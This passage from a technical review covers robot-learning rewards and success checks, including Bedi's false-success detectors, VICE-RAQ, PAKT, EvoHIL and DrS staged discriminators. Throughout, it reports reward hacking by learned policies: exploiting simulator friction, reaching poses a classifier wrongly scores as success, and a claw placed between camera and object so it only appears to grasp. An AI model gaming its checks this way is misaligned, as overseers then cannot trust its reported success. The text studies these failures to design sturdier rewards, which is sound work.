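Even the plain contact test rejects the flipped brick, so combining it with the height test would have removed that exploit. None of the three tests detects excess friction, because the simulator computes them with the same physics the policy exploited. Designers have to address friction separately, by varying it as the ByteDance group did or by trying the policy on a real robot. The last row shows the failure Popov and colleagues saw with bricks, and detecting it requires a test that takes the next stage into account.

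Rewarding a policy for how long it holds an object can favor a grip that never passes the check. Suppose holding the object for the whole check earns a reward of 1,000. A grip that always slips 60% of the way through earns 600 on every attempt, while one that holds to the end half the time and otherwise fails immediately averages 500. Training therefore favors the first grip, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would favor the second. However, rewarding hold time also lets the policy learn from grasps that almost hold.

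Zhang and colleagues also tested their policies on a real arm, with 20 attempts per object. Policies without touch sensing had succeeded in 18% of simulated attempts on a cola can, 46% on a box and 26% on a banana, but they never succeeded on the real arm. When a fixed program closed the gripper at the end, they succeeded in 30% to 45% of attempts, so much of the loss came from how the policies closed the gripper. Policies that received the total force on each finger as an input did better with the banana on the real arm than in simulation, succeeding in 70% of attempts rather than 35%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the real fingertips, whose soft, high-friction silicone gives a larger contact area than the rigid fingertips in the simulator.

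### Why the stricter tests give feedback late

A simulator can read a contact flag at every step without affecting the attempt. Drop tests and stability checks move the object, so they can run only after the policy has finished.

Episodes in Merzić and colleagues' experiment have 1,000 steps. If the fingers close well at step 200, the pass-or-fail result arrives 800 steps later. With a common discount of 1% per step, at step 200 that result counts for about 0.03% of its full value. A single pass or fail also doesn't show which of the 1,000 movements mattered.

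Merzić and colleagues therefore made the drop test the largest part of the reward but added smaller terms at every step, including one for the change in the number of finger segments touching the object. Losing contact subtracts the reward that making contact added, so a policy gains no more from touching the object, letting go and touching it again than from touching it once.

Zhang and colleagues subtract 10 points for each step when the two fingers are not both touching the object. They trained with 100-step episodes for their real-robot experiments, so a policy that never touches the object loses 1,000 points, which equals the maximum reward from the stability check. A policy that only touches the object lightly avoids much of that penalty, but a firm grip made at the same moment avoids just as much and can also earn the stability reward. They also began training with recorded examples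 of the precomputed grasps, which sped up learning but did not change the final success rate.

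## How much of the simulator's verdict a robot's sensors can recover

Even drop tests and stability checks rely on numbers from the simulator. A real robot has to judge success from its own sensors, and its check will sometimes pass an attempt that failed. If a team then trains a policy to imitate the attempts marked as successes, the policy is also trained to imitate these failures.

Bedi (2026) calls such attempts false successes. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi measured how many of them one could detect by checking the sensor data again. The experiment ran in simulation, where Bedi could look up the true outcome of every attempt.

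### Two labels for every attempt

The simulated robot is ALOHA, a research platform with two arms. Its two tasks are passing a cube from one gripper to the other and fitting a peg into a socket. A scripted controller moves the arms using the objects' true positions.

Bedi made the script fail for physical reasons in some attempts by disturbing the scene before each one. The object's starting position varied by 1.5 centimetres and its angle by 15 degrees in the cube task, and by 0.5 centimetres and 5 degrees in the peg task. Friction ranged from 0.15 to 0.9. Relabelling some successful recordings as failures would have been easier, but a detector trained on those could learn the relabelling rule instead of the signs of a failure.

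Bedi labeled each attempt with both the result of a simple success check on the robot's joint data, standing in for the kind of check a real robot would run, and the true outcome, read from the object's pose relative to its target. Bedi kept only attempts that had passed the robot's check, 500 per task. Of these, 238 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 peg insertions (31.8%) had failed, mostly because the cube ended up in the wrong place or the peg was not in the socket. These rates depend on how loose the check was and how much Bedi disturbed the scene, so they are not estimates of how often real robots mislabel attempts.

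Bedi then trained two detectors per task to separate the real successes from the false ones, without privileged state:

- The joint detector used 39 numbers that summarise how fast the twelve arm joints moved over the whole attempt.
- The camera detector used three numbers from an image of the final scene: the horizontal and vertical position of the object's coloured patch, and the patch's area.

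The table gives the results on 150 test attempts per task. The counts follow from the rates that Bedi reports.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joints | 69 of 71 (97%) | 77 of 79 (97%) |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 70 of 71 (99%) | 78 of 79 (99%) |
| Peg insertion | Joints | 31 of 48 (65%) | 83 of 102 (81%) |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 45 of 48 (94%) | 101 of 102 (99%) |

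In the cube task, the camera adds almost nothing. Bedi explains that a failed transfer changes the load on the arm, which alters how the joints move. A better joint-based check would have caught these ordinary failures.

On the peg task, the camera detector filters out false successes much better than the joint detector. Before any filtering, 32% of the test attempts marked as successes are wrong. Removing everything the joint detector rejects lowers that to 17% but also discards 19 good attempts. Filtering with the camera detector lowers it to 3% and discards one good attempt. The test set contains only 48 false insertions, so the share the joint detector catches, measured at 65%, could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, but the gap between the detectors is too large to be due to chance.

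### Differences of one part in a thousand

Bedi warns that even the joint detector's scores are too optimistic. The evidence is a comparison of joint movement in real and false successes within each stretch of 100 time steps. The measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In the cube task, *d* is about 1 in every stretch, which is normally a large effect.

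In the first stretch, however, the averages are 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones, a difference of about 0.1%. The effect looks large only because the simulator is so repeatable that attempts within each group hardly vary. Bedi added no sensor noise, and argues that the noise in a real robot's speed readings would hide such a small difference. Real arms usually don't measure joint speed directly. As *Physical AI* (2026) describes, the software estimates it by filtering position readings and taking their rate of change, which magnifies small position errors.

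The warning applies less to the second stretch, where the averages, 0.2002 and 0.1929, differ by nearly 4%. If noise added a spread of 1% to each value, *d* would drop from 0.99 to about 0.1 in the first stretch but only to about 0.96 in the second. Random errors also partly cancel when a program averages over many readings. The 97% and 65% are therefore best treated as upper limits, and it is not known how far below them a real robot would fall.

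The joint signal is also suspect because it is already present in the first 100 steps, before the robot has moved the cube and could have misplaced it. For the peg task, Bedi points out that the script steers towards the peg's true position, so the peg's starting position affects both the arm's path and whether the insertion works. The same probably happens with the cube. A detector can then score well by recognising difficult starting positions instead of the failure itself, and that clue could disappear under a different controller.

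### What real sensors add

Recordings from real robots also suggest that joint data alone carries little information about the outcome. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gave a vision-language model camera frames and written descriptions of the gripper's and arm's movements. The model correctly classified 99.3% of attempts as successes or failures. Its accuracy was 98.2% without the movement data and 90.3% without the camera frames. The test set had about 406 failures and only 49 successes, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 89%. A classifier trained on the joint data might do better than a language model given a written description of it.

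The movement data was much more useful for timing. With it, the system located the start of a failure to within half a second in 71% of failed attempts, compared with 31% without it. A gripper that opens too early shows up immediately in its position reading, while the spilled contents may not be visible until seconds later. In a staged reward, joint data may therefore be better for detecting when something changed than for judging whether the stage was achieved.

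Grasping is harder to judge from outside because the important forces act where the fingers meet the object. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 grasps of 200 objects with a real four-fingered hand. The researchers trained models to predict, before the lift, whether the hand would raise the object and hold it for three seconds. A model using the camera and joint readings was right 79.6% of the time on objects it had not seen. Adding detailed touch images from the fingertips raised this to 83.6%, and touch alone reached 82.6%. Reducing each touch image to its average colour removed the benefit.

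Even the best of these models misjudges one grasp in six, but its task is harder than checking a grasp afterwards. Nakahara and colleagues labelled the data mostly by lifting the object and checking its height with a camera. A real robot can run the same check if the camera can see the object and dropping it does no harm.

Bedi's camera detector was tested under unusually easy conditions, on clean simulated images from the same scene it had trained on, where the object could be found by colour alone. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them real-world. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model scored 0.77, but no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, which depend on precise contact. On the same measure,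 Bedi's detectors for peg insertion scored 0.96 with the camera and 0.73 with the joints.

That comparison is a little unfair to the vision-language models, which had to judge unfamiliar robots and camera angles. A model trained on the robot it judges can do much better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained one on 52,598 attempts, and it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by the same model of robot. On robots and laboratories outside the training data, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model without the extra training. A camera check that works well on one robot may therefore not work well in general.

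### When a wrong verdict starts the next stage

A robot may also use a success check while it is working. According to Google DeepMind (2026), success detection lets a robot decide whether to retry a failed attempt or move on to the next stage of a plan. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that check is wrong.

In Hu and colleagues' system, a vision-language model acts as planner and issues short commands such as "pick up the banana". A second model, the low-level policy, turns each command into arm movements. They compared three ways of deciding when a command is over and the planner should give another one, with 200 simulated trials on each of 15 tasks.

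| What ends a command | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| A fixed time of 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| A success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The detector helps most when the robot needs several commands or has to work out what the instruction means, such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". It is also a vision-language model, but it gets contact data from the simulator as well as camera images. Under its instructions, an object counts as picked up if it touches the gripper and not the table, and as put in a container if it touches the container and not the gripper. These rules can also be wrong. A mug standing on a plate while the gripper rests against it meets the contact rule for "picked up", and a banana leaning on the outside of a bowl meets the rule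 for "put in", although the images might lead the model to reject both.

Hu and colleagues then corrupted the detector's answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. They added false positives in some runs, so that the detector accepted unfinished commands, and false negatives in others, so that it rejected finished ones. At 10%, neither kind of error hurt performance, which rose slightly. At higher rates, false positives cut the success rate drastically, while false negatives lowered it only moderately.

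If the detector outputs "no" when the banana is in the gripper, this false negative wastes time because the low-level policy keeps working on the same command until a later check. Each trial lasts two minutes, so there is time for some of these delays. After a false positive, the planner receives a report that the robot has picked up the banana and may issue "put it in the bowl" while the gripper is empty, a command that can't succeed from that state. Hu and colleagues think such false positives probably caused the damage.

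Repeated checks increase the imbalance. If the detector wrongly outputs "yes" with probability *p* at each check, the chance that it ends an unfinished command within *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it wrongly outputs "no" with probability *p*, a finished command runs for *p*/(1 − *p*) extra checks on average. The table uses five checks as an example.

| Error rate per check | Chance of ending an unfinished command within five checks | Average extra checks after a command is finished |
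|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 83% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 97% | 1 |

Ending a command early isn't always harmful, because the planner can observe the scene again and repeat the command. In a separate test, shorter fixed times between commands generally improved performance, which may be why a few false positives didn't reduce it.

All of this assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Hu and colleagues corrupted each answer independently, and they warn that this probably understates the harm from false negatives. A real detector's errors tend to persist. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the banana, the detector may return "no" at every check, and the command could run until most of the two minutes are gone.

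False positives can persist too. Navasardyan and colleagues describe an attempt in which a gripper never closed on some grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the fingers, but two others showed them still on the table. The model was given all three views and still answered "success". A planner could repeat "pick up the grapes" and get the same false report every time. But a persistent error affects only some commands, whereas with independent errors any unfinished command can be wrongly passed at each check. Hu and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much damage a real detector with a 30% error rate would do.

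They also tried the system on a real ALOHA robot, with a detector that had no contact data. It placed 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, against 9 for a simpler planner and 3 for the low-level policy alone. The simpler planner differed in several other ways, so we can't attribute the three extra fruits to the detector. Newer models are meant to detect task completion from video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that verifies a task is complete before the robot switches to the next. The model sorts video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. Many of its errors may be between neighbouring levels, which would matter less than judging an unfinished task complete.

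Neither Bedi nor Hu and colleagues trained a policy to seek out the detectors' errors, so the errors in both studies were accidental. Bedi's script makes the same kind of movement whether or not the detector accepts the result. A policy rewarded by the joint detector could learn to move the arms as they move in a successful insertion, wherever the peg is, because none of the 39 numbers measures the peg. A policy could also learn to repeat the pose that caused the model's error with the grapes, but Hu and colleagues' random errors contain no such pattern to learn.

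## VICE-RAQ: a learned success classifier on a real robot

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real Sawyer arm with a camera-based success classifier as its reward, and described how a policy can exploit such a classifier. The arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slide a book into a shelf. Both the policy and the reward used 84×84-pixel colour images, and the policy didn't receive the arm's joint angles.

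The classifier predicts only whether the whole task is done, so the reward has no stages. The tasks also require no grasping. The robot pushes the mug, and it starts the other tasks with the cloth or book already in its gripper.

### From success images to a reward

The basic method predates VICE-RAQ. A person collects images of the finished task and of failures, and a neural network learns to tell them apart. For each new image, the network outputs a probability *p* that the task is done. Reinforcement learning then uses log *p* as the reward at every time step.

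The logarithm is useful because it spreads out the low probabilities. The table compares the logarithm with a threshold that gives a reward of 1 when the output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

| Classifier output *p* | Reward log *p* | Reward with a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 |

If *p* rises gradually as the mug approaches the coaster, the log reward guides the policy the whole way. But neural networks often switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", which removes most of that guidance. Singh and colleagues smoothed the output with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but made pushing slightly worse.

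During training, the policy then reaches states that the classifier's training images did not cover. Singh's (2019) blog post *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* shows a robot that is supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier outputs 1.0 even though the object is not on the marker. The policy had learned an unusual arm movement that did not appear in the failure images, so the classifier had never been trained to label it a failure.

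The highest reward is 0, when *p* is 1, so this false positive gets the same reward per step as a real success. If the robot can reach the false positive sooner than it could push the object into place, it collects more reward over the episode by doing so. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed classifier is safe from exploitation only if its failure images cover the entire space of possible states. Few people could collect such a set by hand.

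### VICE: the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had already proposed a remedy, known as VICE, in which the policy supplies the failure images. The user provides only images of success. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier stays fixed while the policy learns to increase its reward.
2. The classifier trains again, with the user's images as successes and images from the policy's own attempts as failures.

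In the green-object example, the second step would add images of the peculiar arm movement to the failures. The classifier's output for those images would fall, and training would push the policy toward other behavior. If that behavior produced another false positive, the next round would add its images to the failures too.

VICE doesn't use an ordinary classifier. Its output for a state *s* and an action *a* is

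*D*(*s*, *a*) = exp(*f*(*s*, *a*)) / [exp(*f*(*s*, *a*)) + *π*(*a* | *s*)],

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Training pushes *D* towards 1 for the user's examples and towards 0 for the policy's. The reward is *f*, the part that the network learns. The formula already accounts for how likely the policy was to choose the action, so *f* doesn't have to. In theory, *f* equals the log-probability of success once the alternation has settled.

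The original method needed too much data for a real robot. It learned only from the current policy's attempts, so it took millions of time steps, and it needed thousands of success examples, each paired with an action. Singh and colleagues changed it to reuse all the stored experience from a run. They also sampled the missing actions from the current policy, so a user only has to supply photographs.

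### When the policy begins to succeed

VICE labels every image from the policy as a failure, including those where the mug is on the coaster. Early in training that label is almost always correct, but it is wrong more often as the policy improves.

Suppose an ordinary classifier trains on equal numbers of user images, labeled as successes, and policy images, labeled as failures. If 10% of the policy images show success and look just like the user's, then for every 100 success images with the right label, 10 have the wrong one. The best output for a success image is then 100/110, or about 0.91.

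| Share of policy images that show success | Best output for a success | Reward log *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The reward for success falls as the policy gets better at the task. The policy can still learn, because failures never appear among the user's images, so they score close to 0 and get a much lower log reward. The exact figures don't apply to VICE, whose formula includes the policy's action probabilities, but VICE has the same wrong labels. In the version for real robots, the stored experience also includes all the early failures, so the share of successes in it grows slowly.

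The problem is worse when a success looks different from the user's images. Suppose the photographs show a book only in the left slot of the shelf, and the policy puts it in the right slot. Images of the book in the right slot then appear in the training data only as failures, so the classifier learns to reject them. Singh and colleagues avoided this error by photographing the book in both slots, but 80 photographs can't cover every position and angle that should count as a success.

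### RAQ: asking a person about the highest-scoring images

The second remedy is reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ. At fixed intervals, the program picks one image from the robot's recent experience, and a person labels whether it shows success. The classifier then trains on that label.

From the unlabelled images collected since the last query, RAQ picks the one with the highest predicted probability of success. A more common choice is the image on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. Querying uncertain images improves accuracy in general, but exploitation depends on false positives, which are failures that the classifier labels as successes. These are found among the images it scores highly, and training already pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring images. In the green-object example, the frame with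 an output of 1.0 would be a natural choice for the next query.

With RAQ, a user can label a false positive only after the policy has reached it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement by generating imaginary behavior with high predicted reward and asking users about it before training the policy. They tested this with simulated users on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game. The method requires a model that can generate realistic states, which would be much harder to build for a cloth or a crowded shelf.

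RAQ alone learns only from images that a person has labelled, which are a small part of the robot's experience. VICE-RAQ combines RAQ with VICE, which already counts the queried images as failures, so only a "yes" from the person adds information, by putting the image in the success set. The queries therefore mainly correct VICE's mistake of labelling real successes as failures.

The same image also stays in the stored experience as a failure, but the "yes" label has more effect on training. In the mug task, the image would be one of at least 81 success images and one of at most 6,200 stored images. If each training batch draws equally from both sets, the image appears as a success up to about 76 times as often as it does as a failure. The ratio is smaller early in the run, when fewer images are stored.

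All of this relies on the person judging the image correctly. An earlier experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind showed how that can go wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that a person repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot, and the program fitted a reward to those choices. In a grasping task, the robot placed its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not judge depth.

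Active queries would not have fixed this error, because RAQ would have selected the misleading image and the person would probably have approved it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked.

### Results on the real arm

The table shows the number of labels and the success rates over ten trials per task. The fixed classifier is the basic recipe, without VICE or queries.

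| Task | Success images | Queries | Training time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push mug onto coaster | 80 | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape cloth over box | 80 | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put book in shelf | 80 | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person answered a query every two to five minutes and labelled less than half a percent of the images from each run. Singh and colleagues still considered about 50 queries per run a burden. The labels for one task also don't help with the next.

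The gap of 100 percentage points between VICE-RAQ and the fixed classifier on all three tasks is convincing. But ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, so the differences between RAQ alone and VICE alone may be partly luck. Both methods varied a lot from run to run in simulation, where Singh and colleagues trained each method five times per task.

A success rate of 0% also doesn't prove that the policy exploited the classifier. In the simulated door task, policies trained with the fixed classifier failed in four of five runs, but so did policies trained with an exact reward given only for real success. A policy can score 0% because its reward is wrong or because its reward gives too little guidance.

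The cloth task also included a comparison with a reward based on the distance from the gripper to a target position. A robot can measure that distance accurately with its own encoders, so the policy had no classifier to exploit. But the reward didn't measure the state of the cloth, and the policy moved the gripper straight to the target and left the cloth badly draped.

These tasks are short, and one image is enough to judge each. VICE-RAQ failed when Mu and colleagues later compared it with their own method on ManiSkill tasks.

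### Frozen classifiers in current practice

The classifiers in *PAKT*, from September 2026, are closer to the fixed classifier that scored 0% than to VICE-RAQ, because they don't change during reinforcement learning. PAKT trains a real Franka arm on four assembly tasks: inserting a peg, a memory module, a fixture and a busbar (a metal part that carries electrical power). Each task has its own classifier, which takes images from cameras on the robot's wrist. Most of the classifier is a frozen ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Only the layers on top of it are trained on the task. The reward threshold is 0.85.

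Data collected beforehand protects the classifier against false positives. An operator steers the robot and holds down a button while the task is complete, which labels those frames as successes and all others as failures. This gives about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task. The operator deliberately includes failures that look almost right, such as a half-inserted part, a module seated on one side only, or one touching the wrong slot.

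PAKT follows the reward recipe of HIL-SERL, for which Luo and colleagues also collect any extra examples before reinforcement learning begins. In both systems, a person has to anticipate the misleading images, while RAQ finds them in the robot's experience.

Even a small error rate adds up over repeated checks. An attempt to insert the peg can last 150 steps, so a classifier that wrongly accepted 1% of failure images at random would give at least one reward in 78% of full-length failed attempts. Real errors are more likely to cluster around states that look nearly finished, where a policy learning to insert a part spends much of its time. The accuracy above 95% that Luo and colleagues report for their classifiers is therefore reassuring only if the test images include enough of these near misses.

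The resulting policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. With HIL-SERL's original controller and input device, the same learning method succeeded in 88% of trials on the memory module and 85% on the busbar. PAKT's experiments varied the controller and how the operator guided the arm, but not the classifier, so they don't measure how much the near misses helped.

A fixed classifier is enough here, probably because the policy has far fewer chances to find strange states than one that explores freely for hours. The robot already holds the part at the start, and its starting position varies by only 2 centimetres in each horizontal direction. It learns from 20 demonstrations, and an operator takes over when it goes wrong. A few thousand images can therefore cover most of what the cameras will see. Teams that want to avoid training a classifier for every task can use a general-purpose reward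 model, but these models also have false positives. *Robometer* (2026) reports that an earlier model, RoboReward, often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object.

EvoHIL, the system by Zhang and colleagues, keeps training its classifier on the robot to cope with changes in the scene, using labels much like those in VICE. A frame counts as a success only if the operator confirms it. Every other frame counts as a failure, even if the classifier accepted it and triggered the reward, so the classifier can't reinforce its own false positives. The policy receives a reward only after the classifier's output exceeds 0.95 on two consecutive frames, which filters out brief errors but not a wrongly accepted pose that the policy can hold.

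In a candy-pushing task whose scene changed twice during training, the updated classifier ended at about 96% balanced accuracy, measured against the operator's confirmations. The original classifier fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison favors the updated classifier because the test frames came from the same pool of labels that it trained on. Any success that the operator hadn't confirmed also counted as a failure.

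Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels push the classifier's output for real successes too low. Successes should still score above failures if the operator confirms the same share of successes everywhere, but that ranking can be wrong if she confirms them promptly in one scene and often misses them in another. The threshold makes low outputs more harmful than in VICE. Under a log reward, a success that scores 0.9 still earns nearly the maximum, but in EvoHIL it earns nothing unless the operator confirms it.

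## DrS: a learned reward inside each stage

VICE-RAQ's classifier only detects whether the whole task is done, so its reward gives a policy little guidance while success is far away. In DrS, short for "dense reward learning from stages", Mu and colleagues learn a dense reward inside each stage. This reward changes at nearly every time step, so training can identify which movements helped. The stage itself comes from the simulator.

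Mu and colleagues also wanted a reward that works for more than one policy, so they split the work into two phases. In the first, a policy practises on one set of objects, and DrS learns a reward from its attempts. In the second, the reward stays fixed while new policies train from scratch on new objects. A policy is harder to reuse than a reward because it is tied to one robot's movements. Commands for a two-finger gripper don't fit a three-finger one, but a reward for approaching, grasping and carrying might suit both. The manipulation experiments tested an easier kind of reuse, with the same robot and new objects.

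### Why an imitation reward can't be reused

DrS modifies GAIL, the method introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). GAIL starts from recordings of an expert doing the task. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's, and the policy earns more reward the more its behavior looks like the expert's. The discriminator and the policy train in turn. Imitation has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.

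Suppose the discriminator trains on equal amounts of expert and policy data, and a state makes up a share *e* of the expert's time steps and a share *a* of the policy's. The best output for that state is *e*/(*e* + *a*). If "cube held near the goal" makes up 10% of the expert's steps and 1% of an early policy's, the best output is 10/11, or about 0.91. Once the policy also spends 10% of its steps there, the best output is 0.5. At convergence, the best output is 0.5 for every state that the expert and the policy visit.

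This doesn't harm the policy just trained, because it learned from earlier versions of the discriminator. But a new policy trained on the final version would get the same reward for holding the cube near the goal as for reaching towards the cube. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded for this reason that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. They instead used the formula that VICE later adopted, whose learned term *f* remains informative after the discriminator's output settles at one half.

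DrS fixes this by labeling attempts as successes or failures, regardless of their source, and training the discriminator to separate the two. "Cube held near the goal" stays common in successes and rare in failures however good the policy becomes. If it makes up 10% of the states in successes and 1% in failures, the discriminator's best output for it stays at 0.91. The policy's own successful attempts also count as successes, whereas VICE mistakenly treats them as failures.

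This requires both successful and failed attempts. The program stores all past attempts, so the early failures remain available after the policy has improved. There may be no successes at the start, but expert demonstrations can supply them. Mu and colleagues describe demonstrations as optional but used them in all three of their manipulation experiments.

### One discriminator for each stage

With several stages, a single label of success or failure wastes information. An attempt that grasps the cube and drops it has failed, but its approach to the cube was good. DrS therefore gives each attempt a stage index, the highest stage that any of its states reached, and trains a separate stage discriminator for each stage. For the discriminator of stage *k*, attempts with an index above *k* are positive data and the rest are negative data. The three attempts at the cube task from the start of the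 report would get these labels:

| Attempt | Stage index | Stage 0 (reach and grasp) | Stage 1 (carry to the point) | Stage 2 (come to rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps, carries, stops at the point | 3 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Grasps, then drops the cube | 1 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Never touches the cube | 0 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Every state in an attempt gets the same label. After the drop, the second robot may move its empty gripper around, and those states still count as positive data for stage 0. The labels are therefore noisy for individual states, and the discriminator has to learn from how often states appear in the positive data compared with the negative data.

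The training loop in the first phase has four steps, of which the last three repeat:

1. Put the demonstrations, if there are any, in the store of completed attempts.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator and file each attempt under its stage index.
3. Train each discriminator on a sample of its positive and negative data.
4. Train the policy on stored time steps, computing their rewards afresh with the current discriminators.

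Mu and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can learn from old experience. The discriminators are small networks, each with one hidden layer of 32 units.

The reward for arriving in a state *s*′ at stage *k* is

*R*(*s*′) = *k* + *α* tanh(*D*ₖ(*s*′)), with *α* = 1/3.

Here *D*ₖ is the raw output of the discriminator for stage *k*. It can be any number, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. If training draws equally from the positive and negative data, and a state is *r* times as common in the positive data as in the negative, the best raw output is log *r*. Then tanh(log *r*) equals (*r*² − 1)/(*r*² + 1), which gives the following rewards.

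| How common the state is in positive data, relative to negative data | tanh(*D*ₖ) | Added to *k* |
|---|---|---|
| One third as common | −0.80 | −0.27 |
| Equally common | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as common | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Three times as common | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Ten times as common | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The reward is nearly flat beyond a ratio of about three. If a discriminator learns to separate the two sets almost perfectly, most states end up near one extreme or the other, and the reward offers little guidance between them. Mu and colleagues stop training a discriminator once its success rate is high enough. They found that this saves computation and makes the reward more robust, the latter possibly for this reason.

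DrS gets the stage number *k* in the formula from the simulator's stage indicators at every time step, in both phases, rather than learning it. On a new faucet, for example, the program needs the simulator's measurements of how fast the handle is turning and how far it has turned to choose a discriminator. In most of the experiments, the discriminators also take simulator state as input. A version that also took a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces in the scene, did about as well, but its stage number still came from the simulator.

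### What an error in each part can earn

Rewards in stage *k* lie between *k* − 1/3 and *k* + 1/3. Any *α* below 1/2 keeps the ranges of neighbouring stages apart, and *α* = 1/3 leaves a gap of at least 1/3 between them. Each range is 2/3 wide, so a discriminator error changes the reward by less than 2/3 per step.

A false positive from the next stage's indicator moves the state's reward into a higher range. The reward rises by at least 1/3, from the top of one range to the bottom of the next, and at most 5/3, from the bottom of one to the top of the next. The finished state has no discriminator of its own, so if its reward is just its stage number, a false "finished" adds between 2/3 and 4/3.

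The difference grows over an episode. The table shows the ten-step episode from the start of the report, in which a faulty grasp check passes from the second step on while the gripper hovers in front of the cube.

| Attempt | Semi-sparse total | Possible total with DrS |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Triggers the faulty grasp check for nine steps | 9 | 5.7 to 12.3 |
| Never leaves stage 0, but gets the discriminator's top score throughout | 0 | 3.3 |

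In this example, a policy that exploits the grasp check can outscore one that completes the task, but a policy that exploits only the discriminator can't. The formula therefore implies that exploiting the stage indicator earns more reward than exploiting the discriminator. This is an inference, since Mu and colleagues did not train policies against a faulty indicator.

Discounting weakens the protection against discriminator errors. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward five steps ahead counts for about a third of its value. Suppose the discriminator wrongly gives its top score to one pose. A policy that stays there earns *k* + 1/3 at every step. A policy that leaves, passes through states that earn exactly *k*, and reaches the next stage after *m* steps earns *k* + 1 at every step from then on. Leaving is better only if 0.8ᵐ is above 1/3, which means the next stage is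 at most four steps away, or a fifth of a second at ManiSkill's default of 20 actions per second. Rewards from later stages increase the value of leaving, but a discriminator error could still stall a policy, much as the grasp reward stalled the policies that held a Lego brick and never stacked it.

In the first phase, DrS can correct such an error by itself. Attempts that stall in the pose never get past stage *k*, so they become negative data and the pose's score falls. In the second phase, the discriminators are frozen, so an error that only the new policy encounters stays in the reward.

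A false positive from an indicator does more lasting damage because it also corrupts the labels. The stage index is a maximum, so a single time step with a false grasp marks the whole attempt as past stage 0. The discriminator for stage 0 then learns to reward whatever came before the false grasp. If a grasp check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing at each time step, 63% of the 100-step attempts without a grasp would get the wrong label. Similarly, if a robot kicked the cabinet door open, every discriminator for that task would be trained with the kick as an example of success.

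### Results on objects the reward had not seen

Mu and colleagues tested DrS on the three ManiSkill task families whose checks are described earlier. In each family, a single policy had to learn to handle all the test objects.

| Task family | Objects for learning the reward | Objects for testing it | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 74 | About 1,600 | 100 |
| Turn faucet | 10 | 50 | 100 |
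| Open cabinet door | 4 | 6 | 200 |

The DrS paper trained policies five times with each reward. DrS beat the semi-sparse reward in all three task families. Since both rewards use the same stage indicators, this is good evidence that the discriminators add useful guidance. DrS performed about as well as ManiSkill's hand-written reward on pick-and-place and faucets, but the paper doesn't report such a match for doors.

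The pick-and-place result is the strongest evidence that the learned reward can be reused, because testing used over twenty times as many objects as training. The door result is based on only six doors.

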